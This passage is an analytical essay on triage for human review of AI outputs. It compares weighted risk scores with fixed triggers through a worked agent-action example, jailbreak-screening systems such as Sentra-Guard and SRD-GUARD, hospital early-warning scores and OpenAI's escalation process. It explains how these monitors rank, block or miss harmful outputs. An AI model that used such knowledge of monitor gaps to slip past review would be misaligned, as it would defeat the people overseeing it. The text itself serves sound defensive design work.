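In one of Dawes's own examples, a single cue also did best. Loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and got 74% right on average. Fitted linear models got about 78% right, and the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, got 80% right.

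Tallying, which counts the cues, is the simplest equal-weight score. It performs badly at the company. Reviewers would read the actions with three cues, then those with two, then a random sample of those with one, and would catch about 113 harmful actions in 500 reads. Reading only the actions with cue A would catch 120 in fewer than half as many reads. Tallying gives irreversibility and personal data the same weight, although the weight for irreversibility should be almost three times as large.

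Dawes warned that equal weighting makes sense only after standardising the cues, which means dividing each by its standard deviation. For yes-or-no cues like these, this gives the rarer ones more weight. The company's weights become 6.85, 3.52 and 3.25, which put the eight profiles in the same order as the ideal score, so 500 reads again catch 142. The company could calculate these weights from the frequency of each cue, without labelling any actions. This works partly by luck, because the company's strongest warning happens to be its rarest. A rare but harmless cue would also get a high weight.

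### Fitted scores and calibration

With enough labels, the company can instead estimate the weights by logistic regression. This method uses the same formula as the derived score, a constant plus a weight for each cue, and finds the values that make the recorded labels most probable. It estimates all the weights together, so it usually gives overlapping cues less weight. Weights calculated one cue at a time would count the same evidence twice if, for example, the second model flagged mainly irreversible actions.

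Rounding the fitted weights produces a point score that people can add up in their heads. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) made one in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial or set bail. They fitted a logistic regression to defendants' ages and past failures to appear in court, rescaled the weights so that the largest was 10, and rounded them to whole numbers. Defendants aged 18 to 20 get 8 points and those over 50 get none. One missed court date adds 6 points, and four or more add 10.

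One version of the rule releases everyone who scores below 10.5. A 55-year-old who has missed four court dates scores 10 and is released, while a 19-year-old who has missed one scores 14 and faces bail. The rule is compensatory, so being older can offset even the worst possible record.

The company's weights would round to 10, 5 and 4 on this scale, which preserves the ranking. On a five-point scale they would round to 5, 2 and 2. Cues B and C would then tie, and review would miss one or two more harmful actions a day.

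Other learned models, such as random forests and neural networks, can weight one cue differently depending on another. For example, personal data might matter only when an agent sends it outside the company. These models often output a probability of error, as does the one Bachar and colleagues trained for moderation.

A score is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that about 30% of the actions it gives a 30% chance of harm are harmful. The company can compare a calibrated score directly with its cost threshold of 1.25%. At that threshold, exactly the actions with at least one cue are worth reviewing. If reviews became cheaper, the company could lower the threshold without changing the weights. It can't use a bare count of cues this way until someone measures how often actions with each count are harmful.

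A score can rank outputs well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the company fitted its score to a dataset in which half the actions were harmful. The weights would stay the same, but the starting odds of harm would be 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 49. An action with no cues would appear to have a 13% chance of harm instead of 0.3%, and all 10,000 actions would pass the cost threshold. The ranking would not change, so reading the 500 highest-scoring actions would still catch 142 harmful ones. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one. It depends only on the ranking, so it would not change either, and a high AUROC is therefore no evidence of calibration.

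The company could fix this error by subtracting 3.89, the logarithm of 49, from every score. Other distortions are harder to correct. When Jung and colleagues needed accurate probabilities to estimate the effects of their bail rules, they chose a form of logistic regression over random forests, which classify very well but have a reputation for poor calibration. Calibration is also hard to check when harm is rare. In a sample of 1,000 low-risk actions, we would expect about three harmful actions if the risk were 0.3% and about 12 if it were 1.25%.

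### Two scores for AI systems

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, use a weighted sum to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model break its rules. Their system mainly screens prompts, though it can also check the model's answers. It combines three detectors:

score = w₁ × classifier + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × entailment

The classifier was trained on labelled prompts. The similarity score measures how closely a prompt resembles known attacks, and the entailment score comes from a general-purpose model that checks whether the text fits the label "harmful" or "safe". If the total reaches a threshold, the system blocks the prompt. Human reviewers get prompts that score near the threshold or on which the detectors disagree, so they see the most uncertain cases rather than the riskiest ones.

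Hasan and colleagues trained the classifier, and they tuned the threshold on their main dataset. They call the three weights hyperparameters (settings the builder chooses) but don't report the values or how they chose them. The system missed only one of 24,145 harmful test prompts, but they give no result for the classifier alone, so it is unclear how much the weighted sum contributed.

Adding probabilities also differs from adding log-odds. If the three weights sum to one, the score is an average, so three detectors that each report 0.7 give a score of 0.7. If the detectors were independent and calibrated, and harmful and harmless prompts were equally common, the combined probability would be 93%, because several moderate signs reinforce one another in a way that an average can't capture.

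In *RubRIX*, Goel, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a tally to assess chatbot answers to people who care for relatives, many of whom have dementia. A language model answers 29 yes-or-no questions about each chatbot answer, covering five kinds of risk such as inattention and false information. The score is the share of questions for which the model identifies a problem. Human checkers agreed with the model's assessments in 133 of 150 cases. Goel and colleagues use the results to get chatbots to revise their answers, but the score could also be used to rank answers for human review.

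Goel and colleagues chose equal weights for the questions instead of estimating them from data. The five kinds of risk still don't have equal weight, because 29 questions can't be divided evenly among them and a risk with more questions can add more to the score. They acknowledge that yes-or-no scoring may hide differences in severity. In one of their examples, a caregiver mentions that an elderly father has talked of killing himself, and the chatbot discusses pain medication and catheters without addressing the remark. If that omission triggers one question, it adds 1/29, or about 0.034, to the score, the same as any other problem on the list.

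## The case for fixed triggers on top of a score

In Goel and colleagues' tally, a chatbot answer that ignores a mention of suicide may gain only 1/29 of a point. One fix is to keep the tally but make this failure a fixed trigger, a cue that always sends the answer to human review, whatever its score. Supporters of this design combine the two methods, using a few triggers for the harms that an organisation must not miss and the score to rank everything else.

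A trigger matters only if it escalates outputs that the score alone would not. If the company with 10,000 agent actions a day made irreversibility (cue A) a trigger, nothing would change, because its score already puts all 218 irreversible actions among the top 312 and its reviewers can read 500.

### Probable harm and severe harm

An organisation may want a trigger because a cue makes harm very likely, or because the harm would be so severe that even a small chance of it justifies a review. People often confuse these reasons because both lead to always reviewing certain outputs.

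A well-fitted score already gives a large weight to a cue that makes harm very probable, so a fixed trigger on that cue mainly protects against a badly fitted score. For example, the company's simple count of cues catches only about 113 harmful actions in 500 reads. If every irreversible action went to review first and the count ranked the rest, the same 500 reads would catch about 141, compared with 142 for the ideal score.

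The cost threshold, c/(rL), accounts for severity and was one in 80 for a loss of 500. Suppose that 40 of the company's actions each day change its customer database, and that wiping the database would cost 500,000. The threshold then falls to 5/400,000, or one in 80,000. Nearly all of these actions are probably riskier than that, so weighing probability against loss leads the company to review all 40, without a special rule for disasters.

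The company can build severity into its score by ranking actions by p × L, the probability of harm times the loss, instead of p alone. The logarithm of this product is log p + log L, so severity becomes one more term in the sum. A loss 1,000 times as large adds 6.9, more than the 5.00 that irreversibility adds, but other facts can still offset it. If the company began keeping a backup that restores the database in minutes, the loss might drop to 500, and most of these actions would no longer be worth reviewing, but a fixed trigger would still send them to review.

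A fixed trigger is useful mainly because it doesn't require the company to estimate the chance of a disaster, which is too small to measure. After n database actions without a disaster, the company can be 95% confident only that the chance of one per action is below about 3/n. To get that figure down to one in 80,000, it would need 240,000 actions without a disaster, which would take more than 16 years at 40 actions a day.

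Dangerous database changes can still get through with a fixed trigger in place. Reviewers who catch four harms in five would miss one dangerous change in five, and the trigger can't fire on a database change that the software doesn't recognise as one.

### Which check comes first

The most direct design checks for triggers first. Every output with a trigger cue goes into the review queue. The score ranks the rest, and reviewers use their remaining capacity to read the highest-scoring ones.

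*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes a system that screens prompts in a similar order, but blocks the worst ones instead of sending them to people. A language model first rewrites each prompt in five plainer ways to strip away disguises such as a fictional setting. Four models then rate the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages the four ratings for each version. It blocks the prompt if any version averages 6 or more, and passes it unchanged if every version averages below 3. Any other prompt goes through with a warning, sometimes in its riskiest rewritten form. The rule is compensatory within each version, because low ratings can offset a high one: ratings of 9, 5, 5 and 4 average 5.75, which is below the blocking limit. It is non-compensatory across versions, because a single version that reaches the limit blocks the prompt however low the other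 five score.

The company could instead score every action first and use the triggers as a veto, pulling back any action it was about to release that shows a trigger cue. With a fixed score threshold and no limit on reviews, this escalates exactly the same actions as checking the triggers first, but with a budget of 500 reviews it may not. The 500 highest-scoring actions already fill the queue, so if the triggers pull back 100 more, the company has to find more reviewers or drop the 100 lowest-scoring actions from the queue. A practical advantage of the veto is that the company can see what each trigger adds, because every action pulled back is one it would have released on the score alone.

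The company could also use the cues as a first screen and run a slow, careful model on only the 1,943 actions that show at least one. If this model flagged 90% of the harmful actions it examined and 10% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to the cues, reviewers would get about 335 actions. Of these, 158 would be harmful, compared with the 142 harmful actions the score catches, and the total would fit the review budget.

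However, the screen releases 24 harmful actions that show no cue, and no later check can recover them. The overall hit rate is the product of the two stages' hit rates, here 88% × 90% = 79%, so the screen should flag actions readily and leave the finer sorting to the second stage. With cue A alone as the screen, the careful model would find only 108 harmful actions.

### What triggers cost in reviews

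When the queue is full, each review that a trigger requires displaces one that would have been chosen by score. The lowest-ranked actions the company reviews are those that only the second model flagged, which have a 3.3% chance of harm. Reviewing 40 database changes a day would displace 40 of these reviews, which would have caught about 1.3 ordinary harms. Counting that loss raises the threshold for a database change from one in 80,000 to about one in 30,000. The trigger could easily still be worthwhile.

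Fixed triggers cause problems as they accumulate. In the table, we assume that each trigger sends reviewers 100 actions a day that show none of the three cues, and that 0.3% of these actions are harmful.

| Triggers | Reads left for the score | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 142 |
| 1 | 400 | 139 |
| 2 | 300 | 135 |
| 3 | 200 | 115 |
| 4 | 100 | 85 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Reviewers give up about three catches for the first trigger and about 83 for the fifth. The first is worthwhile if the harms it catches are more than 11 times as serious as ordinary ones, while the fifth would need harms about 280 times as serious. A team that adds a trigger after every incident and never removes one could reach the bottom of the table even if each decision looked reasonable. Capping the triggers' share of the queue could prevent this. At this company, reviewers could spend up to 188 reads on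 triggered cases and give up about six ordinary catches.

*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* gives an example of too many triggers. Patients on surgical wards wore sensors, and an alarm sounded whenever any single vital sign went out of range.

The alarms gave early warning of 13 of the 15 complications. But each patient set off an average of two alarms a day, and 84% of alarms were false. A ward of 30 patients would have about 60 alarms a day, about 50 of them false.

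### Hospital early-warning scores

Hospitals have also tested triggers and scores together, for much longer than AI developers have. Since 2012, many British hospitals have used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). Six vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, are each scored from 0 to 3 depending on how far they are from normal, and a patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more points. Staff call a doctor if the total is 5 or more, or if any one sign scores 3, even if everything else is normal. The group that developed the score added the single-sign trigger by consensus, as a pragmatic choice.

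*Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2015) tested the trigger on 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays in Portsmouth. The hospital wasn't using the trigger at the time, so the researchers could calculate what it would have added. They counted a rule as detecting an emergency if it would have triggered a call to a doctor in the 24 hours before a death, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care.

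| Rule | Calls per day | Emergencies detected per day | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 220 | 2.99 | 93.6% |
| Total of 5 or more, or a 3 on any sign | 307 | 3.08 | 96.3% |

The trigger adds 87 calls a day and detects one more emergency about every 11 days. Each extra detection therefore takes roughly 1,000 extra calls, compared with about 74 calls per detection with the score alone. A patient whose total of 3 came from one extreme sign had about a quarter of the risk of a patient with a total of 5. One extreme sign seemed more dangerous than several mild ones with the same total, but the difference was not statistically significant.

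Jarvis and colleagues accept that very low blood pressure needs a response whatever the total score, but suggest reserving the trigger for more extreme values, perhaps those as risky as a total of 5. The trigger and the score would then prompt a response at the same level of risk. The study may also understate the trigger's value. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and one alarming sign may have worried them more than several mild ones. If early treatment then prevented some emergencies, extreme signs would look safer than they are.

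Hospitals kept the trigger when the score was due for revision. In the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 2* (2017) for the revised score, NEWS2, a score of 3 on one sign ranks below a total of 5 or 6 but still calls for an urgent response on the ward. *Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score version 2 (NEWS2)* (Goodacre, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) tested the revised score on 3,990 patients at an emergency department in Sheffield. Expert reviewers judged that 164 of them needed time-critical treatment.

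| Rule | Patients flagged | Needed time-critical treatment | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 7 or more | 159 | 62 | 39% |
| Total of 5 or more | 330 | 85 | 26% |
| Total of 7 or more, or a 3 on any sign | 468 | 88 | 19% |
| Total of 5 or more, or a 3 on any sign | 526 | 98 | 19% |

Adding the trigger to a threshold of 5 flags 196 more patients, of whom 13, or one in 15, are urgent cases. The studies counted different things, which may explain why this result looks far better than Portsmouth's. Goodacre and colleagues assessed each patient once, on arrival, and counted those who needed treatment, which is more common than death or collapse within a day.

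Their figures also allow a fairer comparison, in which the score is allotted extra reviews too. A hospital that lowered its threshold from 7 to 5 would find 23 more urgent cases among 171 more patients. Adding the trigger instead would find 26 more, but among 309 patients, so lowering the threshold is more efficient.

A trigger might do better if it used information the score lacks. The existing trigger only reuses vital signs that already count towards the score. Of the 45 patients who needed emergency surgery, antibiotics for an open fracture, an insulin infusion or treatment for a limb-threatening injury, 37 had a score of 4 or less. A nurse can see an open fracture, which vital signs don't reveal.

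Relying on single signs without any score seems to work worse, though the evidence is mixed. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared five systems on about 1.5 million stays in 28 US hospitals. NEWS predicted death with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87, against 0.73 to 0.74 for Between the Flags, which responds to single signs. Part of that gap may arise because a rule with few levels can't rank the patients within each level. In *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*, which covers 1,586 emergency patients in the top two triage categories, both approaches predicted poorly, but the single-sign system had the stronger association with death.

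Staff also apply triggers of their own. In the respiratory unit described in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, 93.5% of total scores of 5 or more did not lead directly to a medical escalation. Staff tended to be more likely to escalate for one extreme value than for several mildly abnormal ones.

### What sends a ChatGPT conversation to staff

AI developers publish much less about their rules than hospitals do. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes one route to human review. When OpenAI detects a user planning to harm other people, it sends the conversation to a small team that can ban the account. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. At the time, it did not refer users at risk of harming themselves to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

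OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives a fuller account of a process that resembles a quick screen followed by more thorough checks. Automated tools flag accounts and conversations. They include classifiers, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. Trained staff then read the flagged material in context and may dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others, even if the user hasn't spelled out a target, means and timing. It doesn't explain how it combines the automated signals, so outsiders can't tell whether a single cue can trigger human review or whether review depends on a weighted score.

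The cost threshold helps explain why the standard is higher for calling the police than for human review. A staff member can read a conversation with fairly little effort, but a police visit can badly distress a young person and their family. OpenAI has raised that concern itself, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation.

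A case from June 2025 shows how much can depend on the later stages. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer* recounts that OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user who had described gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. The company's leaders decided the case didn't meet the standard of a credible and imminent risk, and OpenAI banned the account without calling the police. In February 2026, eight people died in a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and police identified the user as the suspect. A more sensitive trigger would have made no difference, because the automated flag had already brought the case to human reviewers. Mint reports that OpenAI has since said it would refer the same account today.

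OpenAI's referrals to law enforcement have become much more common. It used to make about 15 to 30 a year, according to Mint. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it made more than 200 between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many conversations these came from or how many led to arrests, so nobody outside the company can estimate the precision of its referrals, let alone the hit rate. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing those figures.

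### A trigger required by law

Companies have less discretion over child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report apparent material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they have actual knowledge of it. The duty works like a fixed trigger, but it leads to an outside report, not necessarily to a review by the company's own staff. A provider can't skip a report because the user's other activity looks innocent or because its reviewers could do more good elsewhere.

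OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the centre from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. The number of separate cases is probably lower, because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content.

The law doesn't require providers to search for this material, so those that do must choose how. A score can reduce the number of images reviewers have to check. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a classifier that OpenAI developed with the centre, which gives each image a score to guide reviewers. In early tests with partner organisations, it flagged 48% fewer images but found the same number of abusive ones.

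## When the two kinds of rule agree

The company's tree and its weighted score put the same 312 actions first because irreversibility (cue A) outweighs the other two cues combined. Its weight is 5.00, while the weights for the second model's objection (B) and personal data (C) add up to 2.44 + 1.79 = 4.23, so a reversible action can never score higher than an irreversible one. With cues like these, the company gets the same hit rate whether it adds the evidence up or checks it in order.

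### The condition for exact agreement

Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved a general version of this, which Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, restate. Sort the cues from the largest weight to the smallest and call the weights w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, all of them positive. The weights are non-compensatory if each one is larger than all the later ones put together:

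wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₙ, for every i from 1 to n − 1

Take-the-best compares two outputs one cue at a time, from the most heavily weighted cue to the least, and ranks them by the first cue on which they differ. If every cue is a yes or a no, and each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it, ranking outputs by their weighted sums gives the same order.

If two outputs have different cues, there is a first cue on the list, cue i, that one output (X) shows and the other (Y) does not. The cues before i add the same amount to both scores, and cue i puts X ahead by wᵢ. Y can gain at most wᵢ₊₁ + … + wₙ on X from the later cues, when Y shows all of them and X shows none. By the inequality, that sum is less than wᵢ, so X still has the higher score.

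The same worst case shows that the condition is necessary. If a cue's weight is no larger than the sum of the later weights, an output with only that cue will score no higher than an output with all the later cues, but an ordered rule would put the first output ahead.

Three cues can meet the condition fairly easily, but it quickly becomes harder to meet as cues are added, because the minimum weight roughly doubles with each step up the list. With ten cues, the first weight has to be more than 256 times the last. The weights are logarithms of odds, so if the weakest of ten cues raises the odds of harm by just 10%, the strongest would have to multiply them by about 40 billion. A company with ten useful cues can therefore rule out exact agreement without estimating any weights.

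The proof also requires yes-or-no cues. If the first cue were a risk rating between 0 and 1, an ordered rule would put an output rated 0.51 ahead of one rated 0.50, whatever the other cues were. But in a weighted sum, almost any later cue could outweigh a difference of 0.01.

### Trees as weighted sums

Every fast-and-frugal tree makes the same decisions as some weighted sum with non-compensatory weights and a fixed threshold, and every such sum has a matching tree. *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon, 2017) credits this result to *Categorization with limited resources* (Martignon, Katsikopoulos and Woike, 2008).

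A tree splits the list of cue profiles, ordered from 111 to 000, at one point. Non-compensatory weights rank the profiles in the same order, so a score threshold also splits the list at one point. The company's tree escalates every profile ranked above the one with only cue B present, so it matches the score with any threshold between 2.44 and 4.23. Woike and colleagues match the coronary-care tree to a score in the same way. A patient gets 4 points for the change in the ST segment, 2 for chest pain as the main complaint and 1 for any other finding, and the tree treats everyone with more than 2 points as high risk.

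Any three-cue tree fits weights of 4, 2 and 1, however strong its cues really are, so this does not prove that trees are as good as scores. That depends on whether the weights supported by the evidence put the profiles in the same order as the tree does.

The coronary data weakly suggest that they may not. Two of the 89 patients had the ST change without the other two findings, and neither had a heart attack. Another 17 had both of the weaker findings without the ST change, and two of them had heart attacks. A doctor who judged each profile by its heart attack rate, with a 10% threshold, would treat the 17 as high risk and the two as low risk, but the tree treats all 19 as high risk. An ordered rule can fail on a pair of profiles like these, though two patients are far too few to show that the tree has the order wrong.

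### A weaker first cue

Suppose the company's agents start doing more routine work that can't be undone, such as sending emails. Cue A now appears in 5% of harmless actions instead of 1%, and nothing else changes. The weight of A falls from 5.00 to 3.35, below the combined weight of 4.23 for B and C. The table lists the profiles by weighted score, and the last column gives their places under the ordered rule.

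| Cues present | Sum of weights | Chance of harm | Actions per day | Harmful | Place in ordered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 7.58 | 86% | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| A and B | 5.79 | 51% | 71 | 36 | 2 |
| A and C | 5.14 | 35% | 69 | 24 | 3 |
| B and C | 4.23 | 18% | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| A only | 3.35 | 8% | 442 | 36 | 4 |
| B only | 2.44 | 3.5% | 694 | 24 | 6 |
| C only | 1.79 | 1.8% | 873 | 16 | 7 |
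| None | 0 | 0.3% | 7,733 | 24 | 8 |

With 500 reviews, the weighted ranking covers the first four groups, which contain 100 harmful actions, and 241 of the actions that show only cue A, so it catches about 120 harmful actions in total. The ordered rule puts the irreversible actions first and doesn't reach the group with B and C, so it catches about 111. Using cue A alone would leave the company with 610 irreversible actions and no way to choose among them, and a random 500 of those would include about 98 harmful ones.

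So the weaker cues add 22 catches a day here. Thirteen of those come from using the cues to sort the irreversible actions, which an ordered rule also does. Only the other nine come from letting weak cues outweigh a strong one, and at the costs used earlier they are worth about 3,400 a day.

The order changes once cue A appears in more than about 2.1% of harmless actions. The original example was not very far from that point, with cue A appearing at roughly half that rate.

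The size of the loss also depends on the budget. The ordered rule misses about nine extra harmful actions with any budget between 259 and 610 reviews. Below 168 or above 700, it misses no extra ones, because both rules then review the same groups.

No fast-and-frugal tree can pick out exactly the top four groups, which are the actions with at least two of the three cues. A tree's first step must either escalate every action that shows a particular cue or release every action that lacks it. The first option would wrongly escalate actions with only that cue, and the second would wrongly release actions with both of the other cues.

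A plain count of the cues does pick them out. Hogarth and Karelaia study a hybrid that counts cues first and uses take-the-best to break ties. In the altered example, the hybrid gives the same full ranking as the weighted score, so it also catches 120. The company needs to know only the order of the cues by strength. In the original example, the hybrid would wrongly rank the group with B and C above the actions with only A. But 500 reviews cover both groups, so it would still catch 142, as many as the ideal score.

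Hogarth and Karelaia show that with three cues, the hybrid never ranks a pair wrongly if the largest weight is smaller than the other two combined. With four or five cues, take-the-best makes fewer mistakes when the weights are close to non-compensatory, and the hybrid makes fewer when they are closer to equal.

### Dominance

Only two groups changed places when the main cue's weight fell by a third in the altered example, because most comparisons between outputs don't depend on the exact weights. Three yes-or-no cues give eight possible profiles, which form 28 pairs. Hogarth and Karelaia find that in 19 of these pairs, one profile has every cue the other has and at least one more, a relation called simple dominance. Any score with positive weights puts the dominant profile ahead, and so does any ordered rule.

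Eight of the remaining nine pairs depend only on the order of the weights. For example, an output with A and C should rank above one with B and C as long as A is stronger than B. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multiattribute Choice* (Baucells, Carrasco and Hogarth, 2008) explains the success of simple rules by a broader relation, cumulative dominance, that covers such pairs. One output cumulatively dominates another if, when the cues are counted from strongest to weakest, its running count is never lower than the other's and is higher at least once.

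| Cues present | Count after A | Count after B | Count after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The action with A and C dominates the one with B and C. The action with only A starts ahead of the one with B and C but ends behind, so neither dominates. This is the only one of the 28 pairs for which the company needs to know how large the weights are.

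The proof in their 2005 working paper consists of rewriting the score in terms of the running counts. For three cues it becomes:

score = (w₁ − w₂) × count after A + (w₂ − w₃) × count after B + w₃ × count after C

If the weights run from largest to smallest, none of the three multipliers can be negative, so an output whose count is never behind the other's can't have the lower score. But if each output's count is ahead at some point, some set of weights in the same order would reverse the ranking.

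Take-the-best always respects cumulative dominance, because the first cue on which two outputs differ is also where one output's cumulative count moves ahead. It can therefore agree with a score even when the weights are compensatory. In a review queue, if every action the company escalates cumulatively dominates every action it releases, any weights in the same order would escalate the same actions. In the three-cue example, this condition holds for every cutoff between groups except the one between actions with only A and those with B and C.

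Baucells and colleagues also calculated how often these relations should occur when someone chooses among up to ten options with up to ten cues. As the number of cues grows, simple dominance of one option over all the others becomes unlikely, but cumulative dominance stays much more common.

### How often the conditions hold

Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, looked for these conditions in 51 real datasets from fields such as medicine, economics and sport. Each dataset had 12 to 601 cases and 3 to 21 cues. The task was always to say which of two cases had the higher value on some outcome. Şimşek fitted a weighted sum by regression and counted how often each condition held, both with the original cues and with numerical cues converted to yes or no by splitting them at the median.

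| Condition | Yes-or-no cues (average) | Original cues (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dominance, share of pairs | 51% | 25% |
| Cumulative dominance, share of pairs | 87% | 58% |
| First differing cue gives the same choice as the weighted sum, share of pairs | 93% | 83% |
| Non-compensatory weights, share of fitted sums | 17% | not counted |

(The dominance figures include pairs that the cues can't tell apart.)

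Exact agreement was rare. In 32 of the 51 datasets, fewer than 1% of the fitted sums had non-compensatory weights. But the first differing cue gave the same choice as the full sum in 93% of pairs on average, and the figure was at least 77% in every yes-or-no dataset. In the median dataset, the ordered rule was as accurate as the weighted sum with yes-or-no cues and 96% as accurate with the original cues. In the worst case, it was about half as accurate as the sum.

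Those averages may overstate how well simple rules perform, because many of the pairs are easy. Hogarth and Karelaia examined 20 of the same datasets, using at most five cues in each. On average, 67% of pairs involved either simple dominance or two identical profiles, so all the rules they compared would handle those pairs the same way. A naive rule that picked the dominant option when there was one, and otherwise guessed, came within four or five percentage points of take-the-best.

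A bigger problem with applying these figures to review queues is that Şimşek's tasks compared two options, whereas triage classifies one output at a time. When the review budget is tight, the result depends on the few outputs near the cut. In the altered example, the ordered rule and the score agree on more than 99.9% of pairs of actions by Şimşek's measure, yet the ordered rule catches 7% fewer harmful actions. About 95% of the pairs include an action with no cues, and those actions are far from the cut. Splitting cues at the median also makes each one present in about half of the cases, whereas warning cues in AI outputs are often rare. Şimşek's counts make it plausible that the two kinds of rule often agree, but a company would have to check whether they do in its own queue.

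### Cues that overlap

So far the cues have been independent within each class. In practice, cues often contain some of the same information. If the second model flags many actions because they involve personal data, cues B and C are partly the same evidence.

Suppose, in the altered example, that personal data is involved in 60% of the harmful actions the second model flags and 60% of the harmless ones. Each cue is still as common in each class as before, so its separate weight doesn't change. But once the second model has flagged an action, the presence of personal data doesn't change the chance that the action is harmful. A reversible action with both B and C now has a 5% chance of being harmful, compared with 10% for an irreversible action with neither.

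The ordered rule is right again, catching about 109 harmful actions in 500 reviews, the most any rule could catch with these cues. A score that adds the separate weights still gives B and C a combined total of 4.23, ranks them above A, and catches only about 91. The error comes from the weights, not from adding them, and a logistic regression with enough data would rank B and C together below A.

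When cues are redundant, stopping early works well because later cues are unlikely to change the decision. Adding cues up works better when several are independent and moderately strong, because each one brings new evidence. In a simulation, *The influence of information redundancy on probabilistic inferences* (Dieckmann and Rieskamp, 2007) found that simple rules using only the most important information were as accurate as rules combining everything when cues were highly redundant. When redundancy was low, combining the information was better.

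Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, examined how often take-the-best's choice would change if the remaining cues were also considered. They used data on the populations of cities in Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. Further search was unlikely to change the choice if the most useful cues came first and the early cues also predicted the later ones. Often both conditions were necessary.

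Redundancy here means how often a cue points the same way as all the other cues combined. In pairs of US cities where only one had a metro system, that cue agreed with the others combined 92% of the time. Being a state capital agreed only 55% of the time, so a rule that stopped at that cue would often go against the rest of the evidence.

Correlation between cues is only part of the explanation. Hogarth and Karelaia point out that take-the-best can do well even when cues are uncorrelated, provided that the few pairs it gets wrong seldom occur. According to Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006), in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, take-the-best tends to be more accurate than tallying when cues depend on one another, but the opposite can also happen.

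### Checking a labelled sample

A company with some labelled outputs can test each of these conditions. Dominance requires the least information, so it is a sensible one to test first. The company ranks its cues by strength, lists the profiles on each side of its cut, and compares their running counts. If every escalated profile cumulatively dominates every released one, the exact weights don't matter and the company doesn't need to test the other conditions.

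Otherwise it can estimate the weights, preferably together, and compare each with the sum of the later ones. The result may be inconclusive, because even in the original example a sample of 1,000 actions could easily give cue A an estimated weight below the required 4.23. To see how often the inequality holds, it can draw many new samples with replacement from the labelled sample and refit the weights to each.

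A more direct approach is to label only the profiles in dispute. In the altered example, the company could check 200 actions with only cue A and 200 with B and C. It would expect to find about 16 harmful actions in the first group and 35 in the second, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Collecting enough actions with B and C would take two or three days. A random sample would need about 22,000 actions to include 200 with B and C.

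To check whether a weaker cue is redundant, the company can calculate its likelihood ratio twice, once across all the labelled outputs and once among those that already show a stronger cue. Personal data has a ratio of 4 overall. If the ratio is still about 4 among the actions that the second model flagged, the two cues add separate evidence. If it drops towards 1, personal data adds little evidence beyond the second model's objection. A random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten harmful flagged actions, so this check also works better if the company labels extra flagged actions.

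The company can also run both rules on a day's actions, with its real review budget, and count the actions that only one rule would escalate. This takes no new labels once the company has a score. In the altered example, each rule would escalate about 90 actions that the other would not. If the count were five, the two rules could differ by at most five catches that day.

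## How well each kind of rule predicts new cases

The comparisons so far have mostly used the true strengths of the company's cues. In practice the company would have to estimate them from labelled outputs, and estimates from a small sample are often wrong. A rule that needs few estimates is less affected by these errors, but it can miss real patterns that a rule with more estimates would pick up. The number of labelled outputs mainly determines which effect is larger.

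### Bias and variance

Suppose the company labels a random sample of its actions to estimate weights for the second model's objection (cue B) and for personal data (cue C). The true weights are 2.44 and 1.79. The company could use a separate estimate for each cue, or it could assume the cues are equally strong and give both the average of the two estimates.

That assumption is wrong. The true average is 2.12, so even with unlimited labels the shared weight would be about 0.33 too low for B and 0.33 too high for C. Statisticians call this kind of error bias. The separate estimates have almost no bias, but they have more variance, meaning they change more from one sample to the next. The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance.

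In a sample of 1,000 actions, each separate estimate has a variance of about 0.22. Averaging the two estimates halves the variance to 0.11, but the squared bias adds another 0.11 to the mean squared error. The table gives approximate figures for three sample sizes.

| Labelled actions | Harmful ones among them | Squared error with separate weights | Squared error with a shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
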